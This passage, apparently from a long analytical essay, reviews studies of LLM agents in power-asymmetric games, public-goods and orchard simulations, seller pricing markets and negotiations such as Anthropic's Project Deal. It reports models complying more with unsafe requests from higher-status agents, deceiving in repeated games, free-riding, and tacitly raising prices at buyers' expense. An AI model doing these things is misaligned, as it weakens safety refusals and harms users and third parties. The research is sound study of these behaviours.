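Borah ruled out the possibility that the models were acting out stories about greedy kings. Calling the players "Agent A" and "Agent D" instead of peasant and king made no real difference to either of the two models tested. But the agents couldn't talk, punish the king or join forces against him, so the study leaves out most of what restrains powerful people.

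Above all, the same model played every role. Nadia's agent was supposed to be more capable than the others, whereas Borah's kings were as capable as their peasants and had only the advantage of rules that favored them. SovSim therefore shows what many models did with power that came from their position, but it can't show what a more capable agent would do under equal rules.

### Status without any power

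An agent may gain influence just because another agent believes it is senior. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of agents roles such as school principal and teacher, or judge and lawyer. One agent then made a request that a model should refuse, taken from a standard set of unsafe prompts, some as mild as asking for a dirty joke. Burton (2026) reported the study for the magazine *Science News* in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*.

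All six models complied more often when the request came from the agent of higher status. GPT-5 complied with 5.2% of requests from lower-status agents and 7.4% from higher-status ones, and GPT-4.1 with 6.1% and 9.8%. The gaps were small in absolute terms, at 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points, but higher status raised compliance by between a quarter and three-fifths in relative terms. Agents of higher status were also more persuasive in ordinary arguments, by 1.6 to 6.4 points.

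Another model, GPT-5, decided which answers counted as compliance, and human checkers agreed with it about 80% of the time. That leaves a lot of error compared with a gap of two or three points. But random mistakes wouldn't favour senior agents in all six models, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The effect was generally smaller in larger models of the same family. A prompt that described the effect and told the model to avoid it reduced GPT-5's compliance to 0.3% or less for both kinds of requester, but it worked much less well on the smaller open models.

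*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, varied status and capability separately. Here, too, both agents in a pair ran on the same model. Each agent rated the sentiment of a film review, learned who its partner was and what rating it had given, and could then change its own. When both ran on GPT-4.1 nano, the agent introduced as a junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the one introduced as a senior expert did so in 24%.

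Barkett then paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker model gave way in about 78% of trials whichever title it had. The stronger model gave way in only 37% of trials when it was called senior, but in about three-quarters when the weaker one was. Capability seemed to matter more than rank, and rank mainly strengthened an existing advantage. But with only one unequal pair, we can't tell whether GPT-3.5 Turbo gave way because its partner was better or because it gives way easily to any partner.

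## Mixed groups of models and shared goods

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues put five different models into one group, each controlling one agent under the same rules, whereas Borah gave unequal powers to copies of one model. The agents couldn't talk, saw only the area around them, and were told that only their own score counted. They played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and each could carry a short list of lessons from one trial to the next.

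The first is the river game, in which agents score by eating apples that grow only while the water is clean enough. To clean it, an agent has to turn dark waste into medium waste, medium into light, and light into water. Each step needs a different tool, which the agent makes by picking up two parts in the right order. Only seven of the sixteen possible sequences work, and agents have to find them by trial and error.

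The second game starts with apples in an orchard. An empty tree grows a new apple only while there are other apples nearby, and grows one much faster when there are several. If agents eat every apple in a patch, none grow back for the rest of the trial. Apples are worth more at some stages of ripeness, and agents have to discover this.

Guo and colleagues first tested teams of five copies of the same model. The table covers the five models that later played together. The river figures are averages over the second to fifth trials.

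| Team of five copies | River: cells cleared or lightened in the first 50 steps | River: step at which the team ate its first apple | Orchard: points per agent | Orchard: apples eaten at their most valuable stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 47 | 13.5 | 72% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 18 | 74 | 10.2 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 21 | 153 | 8.6 | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 179 | 9.3 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 | 188 | 8.9 | 37% |

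Claude Opus 5.5 was the most capable model in both games, so the mixed group had one agent that stood out from the rest.

### One agent can clean a river

Free-riding appeared even among copies of the same model. In one trial, a GPT-6 Luna agent ate 39 apples without cleaning anything, while a teammate cleared 49 cells of waste and ate no apples. The two agents had the same abilities and training, so differences in these can't explain why only one of them cleaned. After a good trial, agents that had seen others cleaning often concluded that they could leave cleaning the river to them. In nearly every team, most of the cleaning was done by fewer agents as the trials went on.

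In the mixed group, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent noted that one of the others never cleaned, but kept cleaning. The group ate more apples than any team made up of copies of a single model, except the all-Claude team. But Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

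This resembles the earlier example, in which a skilled agent with no larger stake than the others did all the work and ended up the poorest. It is Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small, except that Claude's only advantage was skill.

It is less clear that Claude acted against its own interest. Guo and colleagues compared its score with what it earned among copies of itself, not with what it would have earned in the mixed group if it had stopped cleaning. If nobody else had cleaned enough, stopping would have left it with few apples or none. In a separate experiment, they had GPT-6 Luna play all five agents and told some to care about the group and others only about themselves. A lone cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent did when all five were selfish. In Olson's terms, the group can be privileged, because one agent may gain enough from cleaning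 the river to do it alone.

Claude may therefore have cleaned because it was generous, or because it correctly saw that no other agent would. The experiment with GPT-6 Luna separated disposition from capability by changing only the instructions. Changing Claude's instructions in the same way in the mixed group would show how much of its cleaning depended on its disposition.

### One agent can't save an orchard

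When each model was grouped with copies of itself, Claude kept the orchard alive much longer than the others did by waiting for apples to regrow. The orchard still never lasted a full trial, and from the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile. The mixed group stripped the orchard as fast as the other models' own teams did, and Claude's score fell to their level. Some of the weaker models earned slightly more than they had among copies. Claude's agent wrote, "Apples held back mostly go to others", and stopped leaving apples to regrow.

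Suppose an orchard has 100 apples and five agents each eat one per step. The apples last 20 steps, and each agent gets 20. If one agent stops eating, the apples last 25 steps, but the other four eat its share and get 25 each. Leaving apples on a tree adds something only if the others leave them there too, whereas cleaning a river adds something that would otherwise not exist, and a free-rider can't undo the cleaning by eating apples.

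To save the orchard, Claude would have had to limit what the others took. The game offered a weak way to do so, a beam that sends another agent back to its starting area and stops it from acting for 12 steps. Claude noted that hitting the worst offender once or twice did not stop it, which isn't surprising, since 12 steps are only 3% of a full trial.

So Nadia's agent would do little good by leaving tokens unused, because the other agents' jobs would use them up. Drawing up a schedule is more like cleaning the river, but a schedule protects the token budget only if the other agents follow it. An agent that is more capable but has no power over the others may be able to persuade them. If it can't, it needs the power to stop their jobs, which it could also use to take their tokens.

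Guo and colleagues ran each set-up on only three randomly drawn maps and sets of rules, so the exact scores could easily change with more runs. The contrast between the two games is more reliable, because the separate experiment showed the same difference in incentives. In the orchard, a selfish agent earned more than a cooperative one no matter how many others cooperated.

### Whether more capable models provide more

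An earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), suggested that better reasoning makes models less willing to provide public goods. Groups of seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-good game. The rules for contributing were the same as in Seyedin and colleagues' game, but agents could also choose a group whose members could reward and punish one another. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed, including 20 extra tokens for rewarding and punishing. In the table, an agent free-rides if it contributes five tokens or fewer.

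| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free-riding | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
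| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, all of which contributed less than the older kind of model. The o1-mini agents argued explicitly that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed, so its agents must have punished one another heavily.

But the table doesn't show that more reasoning means less cooperation. When o3-mini reasoned more, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6, although the 12.6 comes from a single run. At low and medium effort it mostly gave about half of its tokens whatever happened, which is more like following a rule than free-riding. The models also differ in many other ways, including how their developers trained them to treat others. In Guo and colleagues' mixed group, the model that did the most for the river was a reasoning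 model.

Comparisons within one model family come closer to isolating the effect of capability. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode switched off. In a public-good game, the two smallest models contributed everything in the first round, the next size contributed half, and the largest contributed 15%. But in a repeated prisoners' dilemma, the largest cooperated 95% of the time and the smallest never did.

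Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. Asking one of these models to reason step by step before answering reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points, which supports the 2025 result for that model. Reversing the order in which the two possible actions were listed reduced another model's cooperation by 58 points, even though the order is irrelevant to the game. These are all small open models, and larger ones may behave more consistently. Even so, a model that free-rides in one experiment may not do so in the next.

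Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found a better way to tell disposition from capability. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. A fair share is 2 units per round. If the pool ends up below 120, a disaster may destroy everything the players have left. Huynh and colleagues varied the probability of the disaster from zero to certainty. When the probability is zero, contributing is pointless because there is no disaster to prevent.

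Four of the five models paid in anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up 20.9 of its 40 units and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave up 20.0. When the prompt used neutral wording and said that only the player's own final cash mattered, these figures fell to 0.3 and 1.4. Neutral wording alone had little effect, and the models' abilities were the same in both versions, so the sentence about cash must have changed what they were trying to do. Some models could state which strategy would earn more at each level of risk, yet they paid about the same at every level above zero.

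Grok 4.20 was the most generous model in this experiment, but its generosity had little to do with skill. It gave up about 37 units at zero risk with either prompt. In a group with five programs that always contributed the maximum, it contributed an average of 16.2 units after the pool had reached its target. The prompt didn't show the running total, so Grok may have lost count. In mixed groups, most other models contributed less when the group had more Grok agents. With five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, about half a fair share. Everyone in a group faces the same disaster, so agents that contribute less end up with more than the others.

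Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. One Qwen agent could therefore make a group with five Gemini agents miss the target, because each Gemini agent contributed exactly its fair share and the pool ended at 118. These groups reached the target in 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents always reached it. Grok's habit, though wasteful, could help a group succeed. Five Qwen agents and one Grok agent reached the target in most games, while six Qwen agents hardly ever did.

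Mixing models can also hurt the one less well matched to the others. In *When Agents Lie*, a 2026 study of deception in repeated games, agents announce what they will order at a shared dinner before choosing a cheap or an expensive dish. Each agent earns more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order, and if all order it, each earns 2.00. A Llama agent among Claude agents earned 0.02 on average, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. A Claude agent among GPT agents earned 2.00, as they did. The study attributes Llama's loss to differences in how the models interpret announcements, and warns that this kind of exploitation depends on the game. It doesn't separate the effect of Llama's weaker abilities from that of a greater willingness to trust.

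### When the resource is scarce

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a simpler game in which no agent can provide anything. In each round, seven agents decide separately whether to try to use a resource, such as a set of charging points. The resource overloads if too many agents try to use it. The simplest agents decide by flipping a weighted coin. Johnson then added a mix of models, the ability to learn from past rounds, and a tendency to form groups.

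The results depended on the ratio of capacity to population. When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, the coin-flippers overloaded it least. When it had room for more than half, the more elaborate agents did best. These agents usually split into two blocs of three that made opposite choices, plus one loner. A bloc of three overloads a resource with room for two but fits easily into one with room for four.

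By this rule, tonight's token budget is scarce, since it covers only about 35% of what the four researchers' jobs would need. But the experiment is weaker evidence about capability than its title suggests. The agents ran on very small language models such as GPT-2, and "sophistication" meant variety, learning and grouping, not better reasoning. The coin-flippers also had an unfair advantage, because Johnson set their chance of trying equal to the ratio of capacity to population, while the other agents didn't know the capacity. With room for only one agent, coins weighted this way overload the resource in about 26% of rounds, compared with 91.5% for the most elaborate agents.

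Johnson also found that some individuals did very well while the group failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, one type of agent won 84% of the time. But an agent also counted as winning if it stayed away from an overloaded resource. Since the agents avoided overloading the resource in only 8.5% of rounds, at least about nine-tenths of those wins must have come from staying away. Those winners avoided a crowd and took nothing from the others, so this isn't predation.

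Johnson mentions a follow-up by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the small models. This comes closer to testing capability, though newer models have since replaced all three.

### What happens when users copy success

A user may also replace a provider that earns less than the agents it helps. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model for strategies that served either the group or the agent itself, and had it turn each strategy into a short program. This let them run groups of up to 256 agents without consulting a model at every move.

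The instruction to serve the group or be selfish often mattered more than the model. In the public-good game, Claude's programs cooperated in 68% of situations under the group instruction and 8% under the selfish one, compared with 67% and 9% for GPT and 39% and 14% for Gemini. No model family cooperated most in every game. Selfish Gemini programs still produced good results for the group in the public-good game, while selfish GPT programs produced nearly the worst possible. But in a common-pool game with 64 players, Gemini programs written to serve the group achieved only half of the possible welfare, while those of the other two models did well.

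Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of others who earned more. The table shows the results. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total and 100% at the best.

| Game | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 4: users with group-minded agents | Groups of 64: welfare | Groups of 64: users with group-minded agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
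| Public good that needs half the group to contribute | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

With 512 users, there are 128 groups of four but only eight groups of 64. Inside any group, selfish agents earn more than generous ones. Generous agents can spread only if some groups contain many of them and do visibly better than the others, which is more likely when there are many small groups. Huynh and colleagues found something similar when they kept groups at six agents and varied the population size. When the whole population was one group, copying successful agents favoured Qwen, which contributed the least. In a population of 30, it favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share, as long as the risk of disaster was at least moderate.

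These simulations leave out contracts, reputation and brand loyalty. They also assume that users judge an agent only by what it earns for them. Under that assumption, Claude's user in the river game would have good reason to switch to a model that lets others clean, and the apples would run out once too many users switched.

### A public good for sellers

A high price is a kind of public good for the sellers in a market. Every seller benefits when the others keep their prices up, and none can stop the rest from undercutting. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models set prices in a simulated market with four sellers. The models couldn't communicate and were told to maximise long-run profit. Each unit costs 1 to make. Sellers who compete fully would charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round, while a cartel would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. If one seller cuts its price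 to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and they earn 0.08 each.

Gemini opened at 3.00 every time and Claude at 2.50. Both adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped, so a market with Gemini tended to settle at a high price. DeepSeek kept adjusting and usually ended up charging slightly less than its rivals. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Lee's figures imply a profit of about 0.15 for each Gemini seller and 0.19 for each DeepSeek seller. DeepSeek was ahead in 14 of 20 runs and Gemini in one. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only 22% of new undercuts.

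Gemini's role here is much like Claude's at the river. It supplied something that benefited all the sellers but gained less from it than those that followed. Both models still earned more than they would have under full competition, and DeepSeek earned far more than the 0.11 it made among copies of itself. If we consider only the four sellers, Gemini looks like a generous leader and the group looks successful.

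That success came at the buyers' expense. The table includes their gains from trading, in the same units as profit. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Market | Average price | All sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition (calculated) | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.25 |
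| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| One of each, including Claude | 1.41 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| Cartel (calculated) | 2.05 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 |

Replacing two of the four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raised the sellers' profit by 0.23 and cost the buyers 0.29. Measured against full competition, the sellers preyed on the buyers, even though they were helping one another. The market with one seller of each model was the worst at keeping prices up and one of the best for buyers, who benefited from the same kind of free-riding that ruins an orchard.

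In the all-GPT market, prices drifted far above the cartel's, so many customers stopped buying, and both profits and the buyers' gain collapsed. GPT's written plans contained no calculation of profit, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, so the high prices look more like incompetence than an attempt to exploit buyers.

Lee suggests that the models differed in disposition but were about equally capable, because each was its provider's cheapest and used as little reasoning as possible. But providers' cheapest models aren't equally capable. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost twenty times as much per input token as GPT-5 nano, and GPT's drifting prices could well come from weaker reasoning. The evidence that adding Gemini raises prices is only moderate, since the effect was no longer statistically significant once Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures.

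Competition authorities would also struggle to decide which seller to pursue. Gemini raised the price but gained less than the sellers that followed it. DeepSeek gained the most, but it mostly just charged a few cents less than everyone else.

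## Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

When Gemini kept prices high in Lee's simulated market, the other sellers gained too. Two agents haggling over a used bicycle have opposing interests in the price, because every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. But they share an interest in reaching a deal and in finding the terms that are worth most to them together. A more capable bargainer can therefore increase the surplus, take more of it, or both.

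### A larger surplus and a larger share

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games in which the models divided up items, bargained over a treaty, or decided on a shared budget. The researchers measured capability mainly by a model's Elo rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of comparisons between them.

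More capable models raised the joint gain and also took more from weaker counterparts. Some current models are already past the point where play changes from fair to exploitative. The rating used to compare capability measures how much people like a model's answers, not how well it bargains, and models with different ratings also differ in their training. The pattern is therefore good evidence about what happens when users choose higher-rated models, but weaker evidence that capability alone is the cause.

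Calling a share exploitative requires some idea of a fair one. The Princeton thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), an earlier version of the work, used the Nash bargaining solution for items and treaties. This is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal:

(gain of A) × (gain of B)

Suppose two agents have to divide a bike, a desk, a lamp and a rug, and get nothing if they can't agree. Agent A values them at 40, 30, 20 and 10, and agent B at 5, 15, 25 and 55.

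| Deal | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the bike and rug, B the desk and lamp | 50 | 40 | 90 | 2,000 |
| A gets the bike and desk, B the lamp and rug | 70 | 80 | 150 | 5,600 |
| A gets the bike, desk and lamp, B the rug | 90 | 55 | 145 | 4,950 |

The second row is the Nash solution. The agents get different amounts, but if they moved away from it, one would lose proportionally more than the other gained. Two weak agents that never find out what the other wants might end up in the first row. If a much stronger model then takes over for A, it may discover that B mostly wants the rug and offer B only that. That leads to the third row, where the total is 55 higher than before and A gets 20 more than its Nash share.

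B also gets 15 more than it did with a weak partner, but 25 less than its Nash share. If the two agents had already been in the second row, the same change of model would have left B 25 worse off. Whether an upgrade on one side hurts the other depends on how badly the pair was doing before. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, since the other side may lose.

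The thesis used Lindahl cost sharing for the shared budget. In a simple case, everyone pays for a project in proportion to what it is worth to them, like Olson and Zeckhauser's cost-sharing rule for alliances. If a project costs 60 and is worth 50, 30 and 20 to three agents, they should pay 30, 18 and 12. If the first agent were stronger and talked the others into paying 30 and 20, it would pay only 10 and gain 40, while the others would gain nothing.

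### Treaties, extra reasoning and larger groups

Zhang and colleagues found that outcomes in treaty bargaining were more stable across differences in capability than outcomes in the other two games. The thesis reported that signs of exploitation were strongest in the item and treaty games, while the main difficulty in the budgeting game was coordinating when money was scarce. Both results can be true if treaty bargaining often produces unfair shares but the shares don't become much more unfair as the capability gap widens. The results could also differ because the later version covers more models or games.

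Capability gaps may matter less in treaty negotiations because both sides have to live with the same terms. Only one agent can get a lamp, but two countries may both want strict inspections, and a clever negotiator gains nothing by fighting over those. A treaty with several clauses also gives the weaker side more chances to get something back for each concession. This explanation would be easy to test by giving the two countries directly opposed interests on every clause.

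Letting models reason for longer before each move did not reliably improve their results. Extra reasoning often helps in mathematics, but the most useful fact in a negotiation is usually the worst terms the other side will accept, and an agent learns that from offers and replies rather than from further calculation. Models may also fail to use what they already know. In the *LLM Rationalis* experiments, they mostly ignored the leverage that a good alternative to the deal gave them.

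The thesis also reports preliminary experiments with groups of more than two agents. Capable agents could keep their advantage in these groups and sometimes increased it, partly through coalitions. This goes against the hope that weaker agents will band together against a strong one, since the strong agent may be the best at organising a coalition. It may also be the first to propose a deal that the others can easily settle on.

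### Real goods in a secret experiment

Project Deal tested how unequal agents bargain over people's real belongings. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded in four separate copies of the same market, without consulting anyone.

In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people exchanged the goods afterwards, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants filled in a survey before learning which market was real and how the markets differed.

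The same items appeared in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare an item's price when different models bought or sold it. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences were statistically significant and large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

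Opus agents may also have been better at finding promising trades, in which case these figures would overstate their skill at haggling. The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic attributes to the buyer's model, probably in part because the two groups bought different things.

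People also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Some of those deals probably replaced deals that other agents would have made, so they aren't necessarily a gain for the whole market. The four markets averaged about 195 deals each (782 in total), and the real market, where everyone had Opus, had slightly fewer than that. There is no evidence here that giving everyone a stronger model would have led to more trade.

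### Why the losers didn't notice

The survey asked people to rate the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint and each end meaning unfair to one of the parties. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 unfair to the buyer, Opus's gains as a buyer and as a seller would have cancelled out in this average. But satisfaction ratings, which wouldn't cancel out this way, didn't differ significantly either.

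The survey also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred their results with Opus. The result is compatible with either no preference or a moderate one.

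People saw all four sets of results before ranking them, so Baronchelli's point that the losers had nothing to compare their deals with can't be the whole explanation. Participants didn't know which model had produced each set, and they may have cared more about what they got than about overpaying by two or three dollars. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and better bargaining could not have made up for that mistake.

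Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how well agents predicted their users' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste, and had an agent trade the book for one they would like to read. The employees also ranked ten books, and the agents ordered 61% of pairs the same way as their users, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

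The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users. A strong bargainer that misjudges its user's taste can get a very good deal on the wrong book. Some of the possible gain therefore depends on better interviews with users, which would help people with weak agents as well as strong ones.

### Does the model matter more than its instructions?

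In Project Deal, people with weaker models couldn't make up for the disadvantage by telling their agents to bargain harder. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. Anthropic re-ran the Project Swap trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

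According to Anthropic, an earlier study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiating skill. The study also warned that people could lose money by leaving consumer deals to agents.

In other studies, instructions played a larger role. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. They found that the strategy in the prompt was a central influence on the results. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, "warmer" agents did better in this competition. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model fixed and found that differences between the people giving the instructions carried over into the results.

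These findings can be reconciled. Telling an agent to "bargain hard" adds little if it already tries to get a good price, whereas a competitor who refines a whole strategy may give it something new. But writing a good strategy takes skill, so if prompts matter that much, people with equal access to models would still have unequal agents. And if warmth works, the losing side may feel good about a bad deal.

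### How the best bargainer in a tournament won

The 15,000 negotiations in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* show in more detail how a strong bargainer behaves. Each of five models bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 items. Each side had a private limit, either the most the buyer could pay or the least the seller could accept. These limits left room for a deal that would benefit both sides on 400 of the items, but not on the other 200.

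The seller always named the first price. OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. In each later round, o3 gave up a little over half of its remaining profit margin, faster than any other seller. If its cost was 50, it would ask for about 152 and then about 96, a seemingly generous concession that would bring it down to roughly the other models' opening price.

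With this method, a seller can charge each buyer close to the most that buyer will tolerate. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the easiest to exploit. As a buyer it gave way fastest and stopped soonest, and it kept 11.6% of the surplus when buying from o3, compared with 32.3% when o3 bought from a copy of itself. Although Flash gave way so quickly, it completed only 86.4% of the purchases that could have benefited both sides, the lowest rate of any buyer, compared with 98.0% for o3.

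Multiplying a model's deal rate by its share of the surplus shows who gains from a stronger agent. The table gives every possible deal the same value and averages over all five opponents.

| Agent | Possible surplus achieved | Buyer's part | Seller's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as buyer | 86% | 21% | 65% |
| o3 as buyer | 98% | 46% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as seller | 92% | 46% | 46% |
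| o3 as seller | 96% | 22% | 74% |

If a buyer replaces Flash with o3, the total rises by 12 points and the buyer gains 25, so the sellers lose about 14. If a seller replaces DeepSeek-V3 with o3, the total rises by only 4 points and the buyers lose more than half of what they had. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in their games. The stronger agent increases the surplus a little and its own share a lot, leaving the other side worse off.

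Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (5 December 2026) reported on Yale's publicity for research on which AI model comes out ahead when two agents bargain. The publicity named no models, but it is almost certainly about this tournament, because the numbers of negotiations and models match and four of the five people who ran the tournament work at Yale. The results date from April.

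Skill at bargaining can also come from training rather than size. The same researchers trained two small Qwen3 models on examples of another model's negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them reach fewer deals. After further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1, the models reached more deals again but lost some of the added surplus. The reward in this stage was the same for sensibly walking away as for accepting a loss, so the models learned to close deals. A better reward might produce a small model that a larger one can't easily exploit.

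People who bargain for themselves may soon need similar help. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students on cases from a business-school negotiation course.

### When the provider matters as much as capability

So far the more capable model has usually won the larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that this does not always hold when the two sides use models from different companies. They ran 9,840 negotiations over a quantity and a payment between a supplier and a buyer who knew more about customer demand. The nine models were a weaker, a middle and a flagship model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

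Capability mattered most for the total surplus. Before subtracting losses from delay, the flagships achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus and the weakest models 91.0%. The flagships took an average of 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the weakest models. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the weakest models would do better if each round of delay destroyed more than about 15% of the surplus. Delay between two programs usually destroys much less than that, so the flagships' extra rounds are normally worthwhile.

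How the two sides divided the surplus depended more on the company. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's share varied widely:

| Company | Buyer's average share | Range across its three models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38–42% |
| Google | 50% | 44–54% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 70% | 53–91% |

Among OpenAI's models, the more capable one did slightly better, as in Project Deal. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% from a GPT-5.2 seller, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But Alibaba's flagship, though highly capable, was the weakest seller against other companies' flagships, keeping only 27% of the surplus.

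Qwen sellers kept only 30% on average even when they sold to copies of themselves. Most of the gap therefore appears without any other model involved, so the 27% doesn't show that other models preyed on Qwen. This looks more like a difference in disposition than in capability. A user who picks an agent by its score on general tests would miss this difference, and one who used the same agent only for buying might even be pleased with its results.

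### Patience as a setting

In Liang and Xu's experiments, the division depended most on how patient the prompt told each agent to be. This explained 90% of the variation that the design produced, more than the model's capability or the company that made it. In bargaining theory, patience is a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a deal keeps if it comes one round later.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how patience determines the division when two sides take turns making offers and each knows how patient the other is. The first side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. If δ₁ is the first side's patience and δ₂ the other's, the first side's share x must satisfy

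x = 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁x)

The term in brackets is what the other side would keep if it refused and made its own offer in the next round, and δ₂ reduces this for the delay. Solving for x gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both sides have a patience of 0.9, the first side gets 53%. If its own patience drops to 0.8, it gets 36%, and if the other side's drops instead, the first side gets 71%. The division can become very unequal even when neither side is cleverer than the other.

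A bargaining agent can be more or less patient than its user. The user can freely set the discount factor in the agent's prompt, regardless of how much they actually lose by waiting, so someone in a hurry can send a patient agent. Liang and Xu found that choosing the discount factor well noticeably raised a user's gain, although the best choice depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

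Prompting an agent to be patient may be a cheaper defence for people with weaker models than buying a stronger one. But in the experiment, each side knew how patient the other had been prompted to be. In an ordinary market, the other side may not believe an agent that says it can wait, and if everyone sets their agents to be patient, nobody gains an advantage and negotiations take longer. The 90% figure also depends on how much Liang and Xu varied patience compared with everything else.

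### When a hard bargain becomes predation

An agent selling a bike for someone is supposed to get a good price, so a buyer who pays more than necessary has not always been wronged. Whether the seller has gone too far depends on what we compare the buyer's result with.

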